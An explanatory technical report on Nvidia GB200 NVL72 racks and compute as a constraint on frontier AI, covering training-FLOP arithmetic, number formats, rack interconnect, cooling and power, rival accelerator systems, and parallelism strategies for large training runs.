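# GB200 Clusters and Compute as a Bottleneck in Frontier AI

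## Why large AI models need clusters of accelerators

The GB200 is a computing module that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, announced in March 2024. It combines two of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with one general-purpose processor. Nvidia's main product built on it is the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. AI companies network many of these racks into clusters to train their models and run them for users. Whether the leading companies can get enough of this computing capacity, usually called "compute", affects how fast AI advances and who leads, and some governments now restrict access to it.

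Accelerators are chips built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, very fast. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, names Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000, belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Analysts still count compute in H100s, so the calculations below use that unit.

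### What a model computes

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, plus fixed instructions for combining them with an input. The input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a row of numbers, multiplies that row by one grid of parameters after another, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

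In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its current series, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but each token uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an American open-weight mixture of experts with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active per token. This design lets a large model run with the arithmetic of a small one, but it doesn't save memory. The router may send a token to any expert, so all of them must stay loaded.

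### The arithmetic of a training run

For each token, a model performs one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Each is a floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, so processing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

Training adds a pass in the opposite direction. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook that came out of Google DeepMind, derives its cost from what the program has to calculate at each grid of parameters. It needs the effect of every parameter on the error, in order to adjust that parameter. It also needs the effect of the grid's inputs on the error, because the layer before requires that result for its own adjustments. Each calculation is a multiplication as large as the original one and costs another 2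 operations per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes 4, and the whole comes to 6:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, traces the rule to the scaling-law papers of OpenAI and DeepMind, which also tested it by experiment.

The rule omits most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that, in a model of typical proportions, attention takes T/(8D) times as much computation as everything else, where T is the number of tokens in the passage and D is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With D at about 8,000, attention adds about 6% for a passage of 4,000 tokens, and at 64,000 tokens it takes as much computation as everything else. The rule is therefore close for training on short passages but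 too low for very long ones, unless the designers have reduced the computation that attention needs, as DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, on numbers stored in 16 bits. (NVIDIA's published specification lists twice that rate, which applies only when half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.) At that peak, one H100 would need 311 years for the training run. No cluster sustains its peak. The share of the peak that goes into the model's own calculations is called utilisation, or MFU. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts MFU at about 40% for the best 16-bit runs on trillion-parameter models. At 40%, one H100 would need 777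 years, and 10,000 of them would need 28 days if each kept up the same rate.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | One H100 at 40% | 10,000 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 years | 7 days |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 268 years | 10 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 777 years | 28 days |
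| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | – | – | 2.15 × 10^25 | 1,720 years | 63 days |

The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, comes from Patel and Nishball. They believe OpenAI used about 20,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, for 90 to 100 days. Dividing their FLOP count by the chips' peak capacity over that time gives a utilisation of 40% to 44%, so the figure in the table is at least consistent with their account of the training run.

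### Splitting the work

The 777 years only measure the amount of computation, because the model would not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. For a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, Patel and Nishball estimate that the parameters and the running averages the training program keeps for each of them take up to 10.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 135 H100s. Processing text requires additional memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs again, and these can take up far more space. How To Scale Your Model gives an example with 64 layers and 4 million tokens processed at once, in which storing every intermediate result would take 84 terabytes. Engineers normally store some of these results and recalculate the others, and the recalculation does not count towards utilisation.

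A training run therefore needs many chips, both for their memory and to save time. Engineers can give each chip different text or a different part of the model, and large runs do both. Either way, the chips depend on one another's results. Chips that hold copies of the same parameters but process different text compute different adjustments, which they have to add up before the next step to keep the copies the same. When different chips hold different parts of the model, the output of one part is the input of another. A mixture of experts adds more traffic because the chips have to send tokens to the chips that hold the relevant experts and then collect the results, which makes two exchanges for every layer with experts. If all 52 of Beam's layers have experts, one forward pass involves 104 exchanges.

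The time needed to move data between chips depends on the links connecting them. An H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes a second. *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a typical H100 test cluster in which chips in the same server exchange data at 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, while each adapter connecting one server to another carries 50. Copying the full contents of one chip's memory to a chip in another server through one such adapter takes 1.6 seconds, during which the first chip could do about 1.6 × 10^15 operations. If the chip cannot compute during the transfer, that capacity is lost.

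Adding chips tends to make the problem worse. Doubling the sides of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic needed to multiply them by eight but the data by only four, so large multiplications suit these chips well. Splitting a fixed job across more chips has the opposite effect, leaving each chip less arithmetic to do for every number it sends or receives. All the chips also have to wait for the slowest one at each step. A cluster with fast chips can therefore be slow if the links between them are slow. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for this when they estimate training costs at two Chinese companies. They take those companies' chips to be H800s, which match the H100's peak arithmetic rate but have slower links, and assume a utilisation of only 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. That range is their judgement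 rather than a measurement, but it implies that two clusters with equal peak FLOP/s may differ by half or more in useful work.

### Number formats

A chip can also do more calculations per second when it uses shorter numbers. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, 8 bits 256, and 4 bits only 16. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up less silicon, so more of them fit on a chip, and each byte from memory or the network carries more numbers. Epoch AI's rough rule is that halving the bits doubles the speed. The H100 fits this rule, with a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 989 trillion at 16.

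The practical gain is smaller. Patel and Nishball report utilisation of up to 35% at 8 bits, compared with 40% at 16, which makes the useful speed 1.75 times as high. Mixture-of-experts models achieve lower utilisation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, reports a measured speed of 368 trillion useful operations a second per H100 for DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of V4, at 8 bits on 1,024 chips. That is 19% of peak, in a test that forced an even spread of tokens across the experts, which improves performance. At this speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 30 days for the V4 example. The 28 days above are therefore realistic for such a model, but engineers would probably need to use 8-bit arithmetic.

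Short numbers also bring rounding errors, and developers have to choose which parts of a model can tolerate them. DeepSeek stores the experts of V4 in 4 bits and, late in training, adapts the model to the coarser values. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers, so for now the benefit is in memory. Chips run faster when both numbers have 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for the B200, a Blackwell chip. This is nine times the H100's 16-bit figure, but by the halving rule, a factor of four comes from the format and only about 2.3 from the newer chip. Epoch AI thinks the easy gains are mostly gone because the common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can't shrink much further.

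Companies own a mix of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as its peak 8-bit rate divided by the H100's. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but leaves out memory and the links between chips, an omission that matters more than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that over one year the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so a count of H100-equivalents would miss much of that growth.

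### What the labs use compute for

At the rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the 28-day run would cost $10 million to $20 million. Labs spend far more than this on compute, because the final training run, which produces the released model, is only one of three uses of compute.

Before the final training run, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic training data, and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, which totaled about $5 billion. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These estimates have wide error bars and are based on spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so the final run's share of computation is probably somewhat higher.

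A final run also includes computation that the 6 × parameters × tokens rule does not cover. After the main phase, labs train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters based on the scores. For Beam, this took four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 chips (an upgrade of the GB200) and over 100 million attempts.

Serving users is the third use. It needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token, or about 98 billion FLOP per token for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, again leaving attention aside. Processing 99 trillion tokens for users, three times the number the model trained on, takes as much arithmetic as the main phase of training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving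 and R&D, after giving more to R&D in 2024.

All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a lab that gains users has fewer left for research unless it can get more chips. The compute in newly sold chips has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Yet leaders of most major AI companies say they would buy more chips than they can get, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even the nearly $700 billion the largest cloud companies planned to invest this year would not meet demand.

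Governments also took an interest in compute because it matters for military and economic power to the extent that AI does, and because its supply is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

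## What a GB200 rack contains

A Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, but the larger change is in how many chips are joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fastest links. NVLink joins eight chips in a typical H100 server and 72 in a GB200 NVL72. Engineers call such a group an NVLink domain.

### From the chip to the rack

The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at once, which limits the size of a die, a single piece of silicon. Nvidia therefore builds each Blackwell chip from two dies of about the maximum size. According to Nvidia, the connection between them carries 10 terabytes a second, fast enough for software to treat the pair as one chip. The two dies hold 208 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion on the H100's single die. Each die is only about 1.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic,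 so most of the speedup over the H100 comes from having two dies.

Stacks of memory beside the dies hold 186 gigabytes, and the chip reads them at 8 terabytes a second. That is 2.4 times the H100's rate, so memory speed has grown roughly as much as arithmetic speed.

The GB200 superchip joins two of these chips to a general-purpose processor called Grace, which runs the operating system and prepares data. Grace has up to 480 gigabytes of its own memory, which the Blackwell chips can also use directly. This memory is slower than the Blackwell chips' own, and engineers can use it for data that a program needs less often.

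A compute tray is a flat box that holds two superchips, with four Blackwell chips between them, and four network adapters, one per chip, for traffic to other racks. *Hardware*, Nvidia's guide to its own-brand version of the rack, describes a cabinet with 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Each switch tray contains two NVLink switch chips, for a total of 18.

Every Blackwell chip has 18 NVLink ports, one for each switch chip, and every switch chip has 72 ports, one for each Blackwell chip, so data going from any Blackwell chip to any other passes through only one switch. Each port carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, so a Blackwell chip can send and receive 900 gigabytes a second at the same time. The switch chips also contain circuits that add numbers passing through them, which reduces traffic when many Blackwell chips need the sum of their results.

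Data travels between racks over the slower scale-out network. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a standard building block of eight racks, or 576 chips, on a network with enough switches for every chip to use its full connection at once. Each chip's connection carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, no more than an H100 typically gets, although the chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

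The table gives peak speeds in PFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations a second. The power figures are maximum ratings, except for the rack's, which is approximate.

| | Chips | 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink, each way | Scale-out network, each way | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 0.99 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 50 GB/s | 0.7 kW |
| H100 server | 8 | 7.9 | 640 GB | 26.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 400 GB/s | 10.2 kW |
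| Blackwell chip in a GB200 | 1 | 2.5 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 50 GB/s | 1.2 kW |
| GB200 superchip | 2 | 5 | 372 GB | 16 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 100 GB/s | 2.7 kW |
| Compute tray | 4 | 10 | 744 GB | 32 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 200 GB/s | over 5.4 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 3,600 GB/s | 120 kW |

By these figures, a GB200 rack can do about 1.9 times as much arithmetic per watt at peak as an H100 server. NVIDIA advertises a 25-fold gain in energy efficiency, but that figure is a projection for serving one very large model under a tight time limit, where the links between GPUs and the number format matter as much as peak speed.

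### Counting chips and operations

"GB200" strictly names the superchip, which has two Blackwell chips, so "100,000 GB200s" should mean 200,000 chips. But people often use the name for a single chip, so the phrase may mean only 100,000. Nvidia's usage is also inconsistent. Its article on the rack's performance refers to a training comparison on "32k GB200 NVL72", which would literally mean 32,000 racks with 2.3 million chips. Its product page lists 456 racks, or 32,832 chips, for the same comparison, so "32k" must be the number of chips.

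Power is often the best clue to whether a cluster has 100,000 chips or 200,000. At 120 kilowatts a rack, 100,000 chips need about 1,390 racks and 167 megawatts, not counting the building's cooling, and 200,000 chips need twice that. A wrong guess throws off the compute estimate by a factor of two, since the two counts correspond to roughly 250,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Published speeds include another factor of two from skipping zeros, which Nvidia's chips can do when two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this "2:4 sparsity" among the techniques with a predictable speed gain, because the pattern is regular. But a developer has to zero out half of a model's parameters to get this gain, which can make the model less accurate. Large training runs normally use all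 the parameters, so the relevant speed is the "dense" one, without skipping.

Nvidia's *DGX GB200* specification page lists 8-bit speeds of 720 PFLOP/s per rack with sparsity and 360 without. Nvidia's main product page gives only one 16-bit speed, 360 PFLOP/s per rack or 5 per chip. This is half the sparse 8-bit speed, so it must be a sparse figure too. The dense 16-bit speed is therefore 180 PFLOP/s per rack, or 2.5 per chip. At 4 bits, the dense speed is 10 PFLOP/s per chip, slightly above the 9 that SemiAnalysis lists for the B200, because the version in the GB200 draws more power and runs faster.

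Dividing a sparse figure by two does not always give the dense one. For the GB300, NVIDIA lists 1,440 PFLOP/s per rack at 4 bits with sparsity and 1,080 without, a ratio of 1.33. For Vera Rubin, the next generation, NVIDIA's 16-bit figure of 288 PFLOP/s per rack is already dense. Comparing it with the sparse 360 on the GB200 page would make the newer rack look slower, but the GB200's dense figure is 180.

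Nvidia usually quotes link speeds as the sum of both directions. It describes NVLink, at 1.8 terabytes a second, as 36 times as fast as 400-gigabit Ethernet, but this compares NVLink's two-way speed with Ethernet's one-way speed. NVLink is 18 times as fast when both are measured in one direction.

### Why one group of 72 is better than nine groups of eight

When a mixture-of-experts model is spread evenly over 72 H100s in nine servers, each chip has to exchange data with the other 71. Only seven of those are in the same server, so 90% of the traffic goes through an adapter that carries 50 gigabytes a second. Sending one gigabyte from a chip, divided evenly among the others, takes about 18 milliseconds. In a GB200 rack, NVLink connects all 72 chips, and the same transfer takes 1.1 milliseconds, about a sixteenth of the time.

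The whole model speeds up by less than sixteen times because it also has to do arithmetic. Engineers using H100s can overlap some transfers with calculations, and when a token needs several experts in one server, they can send it there once and copy it locally. But the exchanges happen in every layer with experts, so even short delays add up.

The larger group also lets engineers split dense layers over more chips. Each chip does part of a multiplication, and the chips then have to combine their partial results in every layer. On H100s, this usually makes sense only within a server, for at most eight chips. A GB200 rack raises that limit to 72, although very fine splits are still inefficient.

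The rack's other advantage is its memory. The 10.8 terabytes that Patel and Nishball estimate for training a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would fill 17 H100 servers but fit in one GB200 rack. That leaves 2.6 terabytes for intermediate results, which may well need more. Serving the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would take at least 0.8 terabytes for its 1.6 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. That is too much for one H100 server but only about 6% of the rack's memory, which leaves plenty of room for users' conversations.

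Each chip, or GPU, in the rack reads its own memory at 8 terabytes a second but can fetch data from another chip at no more than 0.9, about nine times slower. Engineers still have to plan where each part of the model goes, so Nvidia's claim that the rack acts as "a single, massive GPU" is a stretch. A GB200 chip's connection outside its rack is 18 times slower than NVLink, a bigger drop than the H100's, whose connection outside its server is nine times slower. A training run on thousands of chips constantly sends data between racks, so its speed depends on how much traffic the engineers can keep inside them.

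### Copper, water and current

The NVLink connections run through copper cables at the back of the rack. Each of the 72 chips has 18 ports, which makes 1,296 connections. Each connection needs four pairs of wires, for a total of 5,184 pairs. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes reference notes on supercomputers, gives a similar count of about 5,000 cables, with two miles of copper in total.

Optical fibre would reach much farther. But it needs a device at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back, and those devices use power. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said at the launch in 2024 that they would have added about 20 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's copper cables have no powered parts. The drawback is that at these speeds a signal fades within a metre or two, so the 72 chips have to sit very close together. (Huawei accepted the cost of optical links in its CloudMatrix 384,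 which spreads 384 chips over many cabinets.)

A GB200 rack draws 120 kilowatts, about three times as much as a rack with four H100 servers. Removing that much heat with air that warms by 10°C would take 10 cubic metres of air per second. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same temperature rise, so 3 litres per second would be enough. In the GB200 rack, liquid flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks mounted on the Blackwell and Grace chips. Fans cool the remaining parts, such as network adapters and storage, so the building needs both liquid and air cooling.

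It also needs a coolant distribution unit, which pumps the liquid round the racks and transfers its heat to a separate water circuit. *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* (2025), a datasheet from the server manufacturer Supermicro, lists a 1.3-megawatt unit that stands in the row of racks, enough for eight racks drawing 960 kilowatts in total. For buildings without a cooling tower or water supply, it lists units of 180 or 240 kilowatts that release the heat into the air, each enough for one rack, or two at most. An ordinary data centre could therefore house a few GB200 racks, but a cluster of a thousand racks needs a building with suitable pipes, pumps and outdoor cooling equipment. The floor must also support about 1.4 tonnes for each full rack.

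Delivering the electricity is also awkward. Power shelves in the rack convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it into a bus bar, a thick metal conductor that runs behind the trays. At that voltage, the bus bar has to carry about 2,400 amperes to deliver 120 kilowatts. The rack has eight 33-kilowatt shelves, so if four fail, the other four can still supply 132 kilowatts.

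The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so denser racks will need a higher voltage. At 800 volts, the same rack would draw 150 amperes and the same conductor would lose 1/256 as much heat. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reported a demonstration of 800-volt direct current at the lab in July. Whether the wider site can get enough power depends on grids and generators.

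### GB300 and Vera Rubin

The GB300 NVL72 is an upgrade of the same machine. It has 20 terabytes of chip memory per rack instead of 13.4, runs 1.5 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, and doubles each chip's scale-out connection to 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. Memory bandwidth and dense speed in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic are unchanged. The upgrade mostly helps with serving large models and with training that sends a lot of data between racks.

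Vera Rubin NVL72 is a bigger step, with a new chip (Rubin), a new general-purpose processor (Vera) and faster links, but still 72 chips per rack. Nvidia first announced it in 2025 as NVL144, because it was counting dies. Nvidia lists 17.5 PFLOP/s per chip for dense 8-bit arithmetic, 3.5 times the GB200's speed. At 16 bits the chip reaches only 4 PFLOP/s, 1.6 times the GB200's speed. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a very large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many chips. That is roughly in line with the 8-bit gain, but a developer who stayed with 16-bit arithmetic should expect a much smaller gain.

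Published bandwidth figures for Rubin's memory and NVLink conflict. Nvidia's product page gives 19.2 terabytes a second for memory and 3 for NVLink, counting both directions. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*, from July, gives 3.6 for NVLink. Other reports from earlier in the year put memory at about 22. According to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*, memory suppliers had trouble reaching the original target, and Nvidia cut it to about 20. That would explain most of the memory gap. The product page is the safer source because Nvidia was still using it in late November, after shipments had begun.

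Rubin's power use is less clear. Nvidia fits 40,000 of the chips into a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip and 180 kilowatts per rack, including the site's other equipment. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial source for a power limit of 2.3 kilowatts for the chip alone, up from 1.8. If both figures are right, Nvidia is probably assuming that the chips seldom all run at their limit. Jon Peddie Research describes energy storage in the rack that smooths out short peaks, so an operator can plan the site closer to average demand. The rack also accepts cooling water at 45°C, which outdoor air can cool in most climates without refrigeration.

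By late 2026 Rubin was in commercial use but still a minority of Nvidia's sales. In early June Huang said it was in full production and named Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle as early recipients, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. Nvidia planned production shipments for the autumn and announced on 17 November that the rack had shipped. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists racks in operation at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, and notes that Nvidia gave no count.

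Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is just under a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales for the quarter, so the great majority of installed chips must still be older ones. The share could rise quickly. Kerravala (2026) writes in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies got Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell systems such as the GB200. Rubin's successor, Vera Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027.

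### Google's and Amazon's fast-linked groups

Google and Amazon also connect their own chips into large groups with fast links. The table compares Nvidia's racks with groups of Google's Ironwood TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 chips. Patel and Singh date Ironwood to November 2025, and Trainium3 began shipping a month later. Speeds are for dense 8-bit calculations.

| System | Chips in the group | How they connect | Speed per chip (PFLOP/s) | Memory per chip | Memory bandwidth per chip | Speed of the group (PFLOP/s) | Memory of the group |
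|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | Switches | 5 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 360 | 13.4 TB |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | Switches | 5 | about 280 GB | 8 TB/s | 360 | 20 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Switches | 17.5 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 1,260 | 20.7 TB |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | Direct links to six neighbours | 4.6 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 42,500 | 1,770 TB |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | Switches | 2.5 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 362 | 20.7 TB |

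Google's group is 128 times as large as Nvidia's, but its chips are less directly connected. Each Ironwood chip links to only six others, in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join up. Data for a more distant chip travels through the chips in between. In a grid of 16 by 24 by 24, the farthest pair would be 32 steps apart, whereas any two chips in a GB200 rack are one switch apart. An Ironwood chip can also send only about 0.6 terabytes a second over all six links, compared with 0.9 for a GB200 chip. Google's layout works best when engineers can arrange a job so that most traffic goes to neighbours, as they can when adding up adjustments during training. A mixture of experts spread across the whole pod would be a poor fit, so engineers have reason to keep the experts in a smaller block of chips.

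Amazon's design is closer to Nvidia's. A full Trainium3 group uses twice as many chips as a GB200 rack to match its 8-bit speed, and it has 50% more memory.

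## Training large models on GB200 clusters

How much traffic stays inside the racks depends on how engineers divide the work between chips. The four main methods are data, pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism, and large runs combine several of them. Each method requires chips to exchange different information, some once per training step and some in every layer.

### One training step

Each training step processes a batch of text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) used batches of 256 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about half a million tokens per step, in a test with GPT-3, an old OpenAI model.

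In data parallelism, copies of the model process different parts of the batch, and the chips add up the resulting adjustments at the end of the step. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that sends the same kinds of messages as real training runs. In its set-up for Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, 32 chips share each copy, so each chip holds about 2.2 billion parameters and contributes 4.4 gigabytes of 16-bit adjustments. That is a lot of data, but it has to move only once per step, and the transfer can start early. The backward pass finishes the last layers first, so the chips can add up those adjustments while still working on the earlier layers.

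The 32 chips form eight groups of four, and each group holds a consecutive set of layers, called a stage. This is pipeline parallelism. The first stage processes a small part of the text, sends its output to the next stage (134 megabytes at a time in the Llama example) and starts on another part. The later stages have nothing to do at first, and at the end of the step some stages run out of work before others. With p stages and m parts, a simple schedule leaves each stage idle for

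idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

of the step. That is 30% for 8 stages and 16 parts, but only 5% for 128 parts. A slow stage also holds up all the others. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and about 37 billion active, is awkward to divide because its first three layers are dense and its last stage also has to calculate the predictions. NVIDIA engineers moved work between stages until the imbalance was below 1%, which made training about 4% faster.

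Within each stage, the four chips split every multiplication, a method called tensor parallelism. In the same example, they combine partial results 34 megabytes at a time and usually can't continue until they finish, so engineers keep these groups on NVLink. Splitting the work very finely leaves each chip too little to keep its circuits busy. Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 test used groups of only four H100s, although NVLink connected eight.

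### Spreading experts over a rack

Expert parallelism puts a model's experts on different chips. Each expert layer needs two exchanges between chips in the forward pass and the same two in reverse in the backward pass.

Sul, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Kittens*, give the dimensions of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, which are enough for an estimate. Each expert layer has 384 experts, so 64 chips can hold six each. The model represents a token as a row of 7,168 numbers and sends it to six experts. If each chip starts with 2,048 tokens and the numbers have 16 bits, the chip has to send

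2,048 × 6 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 176 megabytes,

almost all of it to other chips, and the same amount comes back. Every token also passes through one shared expert, which makes seven, and each expert has three grids of 7,168 by 3,072 parameters. The arithmetic per chip is therefore

2,048 × 7 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 × 2 ≈ 1.9 × 10^12 FLOP.

In a GB200 rack, the two exchanges take about 0.39 milliseconds at NVLink's full speed, and the arithmetic takes 0.38 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. A chip can calculate with some tokens while it moves others, so a good program could overlap nearly all of the transfer time with arithmetic.

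On 64 H100s in eight servers, the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond. But seven-eighths of the traffic crosses the scale-out network, and the two exchanges take about 6 milliseconds. Sending 8-bit numbers and only one copy of a token to each server would cut the exchanges to a little over 2 milliseconds. That is still more than twice as long as the arithmetic, so the chips would be idle much of the time.

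Expert parallelism over 64 chips is thus the clearest example of parallelism that fits in a GB200 rack but not in an H100 server. The message sizes below come from the Llama and DeepSeek-V4 examples.

| Form | What the chips divide | What they send | How often | Message size | Where engineers keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The text | Adjustments to parameters | Once per step | 4.4 GB | Across the whole cluster |
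| Pipeline | The layers | The output of a stage | For each part of the text, in both passes | 134 MB | Across servers or racks |
| Tensor | Each multiplication | Partial results | In every layer, in both passes | 34 MB | Inside an H100 server or a GB200 rack |
| Expert | The experts | Tokens and results | Twice per expert layer, in both passes | 176 MB | Inside a GB200 rack, for groups of up to 72 chips |

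### Traffic between racks

The pipeline and data traffic of a large run still has to cross the scale-out network, where speed depends on which chips are close together. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied ByteDance clusters in which eight-chip servers connect through three layers of switches. Communication took 30% to 50% of the time in production runs. When the chips in a group were spread over more sections of the cluster, bandwidth fell by up to 17% for adding up adjustments to the model and by up to 70% for transfers between pipeline stages. The paper's scheduler places chips in the same group closer together, which made a run on more than 9,600 chips 10.6% faster.

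Other jobs running at the same time can also slow a training run. Raffi and colleagues ran several jobs at once in a GB300 rack and found slowdowns below 1.5%, except in rare cases when they reached 4%. On JUPITER, a German supercomputer with four chips per server, a 224-chip job spread over distant parts of the network slowed by about 15% on average. Placing the job's servers in groups of four on the same switch reduced the slowdown to 5%.

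An Nvidia employee co-wrote the paper. The benchmark sends real messages but replaces the arithmetic with a pause based on the chip's advertised peak speed. Real calculations take longer. On another system, an ordinary training program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark. The shorter pauses make the network busier than normal, so the test of the shared rack is, if anything, a hard one. They also inflate the share of time spent on communication, so the 41% to 58% measured in some configurations inside the GB300 rack is probably too high. The paper's 16-bit peak for the rack, 360 PFLOP/s, also appears to include operations on zeros that the chip skips, which would make the pauses shorter still.

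### Software for 72 chips

Much of the software for expert parallelism was written for clusters of eight-chip servers. Sul and colleagues at Stanford and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, tested several programs on GB300 racks. In nearly half of their tests, a simple program built from standard libraries beat all the specialised ones.

One reason is how chips confirm that data has arrived. On a network between servers, it is usually faster for the sending chip to push its tokens to the receiver, which then waits for a signal from every sender. With 64 chips, these signals added 135 microseconds to an exchange, 18% of the total time. Over NVLink, reading tokens directly from another chip's memory is as fast as pushing them. The receiving chip can detect when its own read has finished, so the delay almost disappears.

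The best amount of text to move at a time also varied widely, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Very small portions leave the arithmetic circuits partly unused, but with large ones the chip has to wait longer for the first portion to arrive. The general-purpose processors in a GB300 rack took 1.5 to 3 times as long to issue common instructions as those in a conventional Nvidia server. Sul and colleagues therefore moved memory management onto the Blackwell chips, so that the chips would lose less time waiting for instructions.

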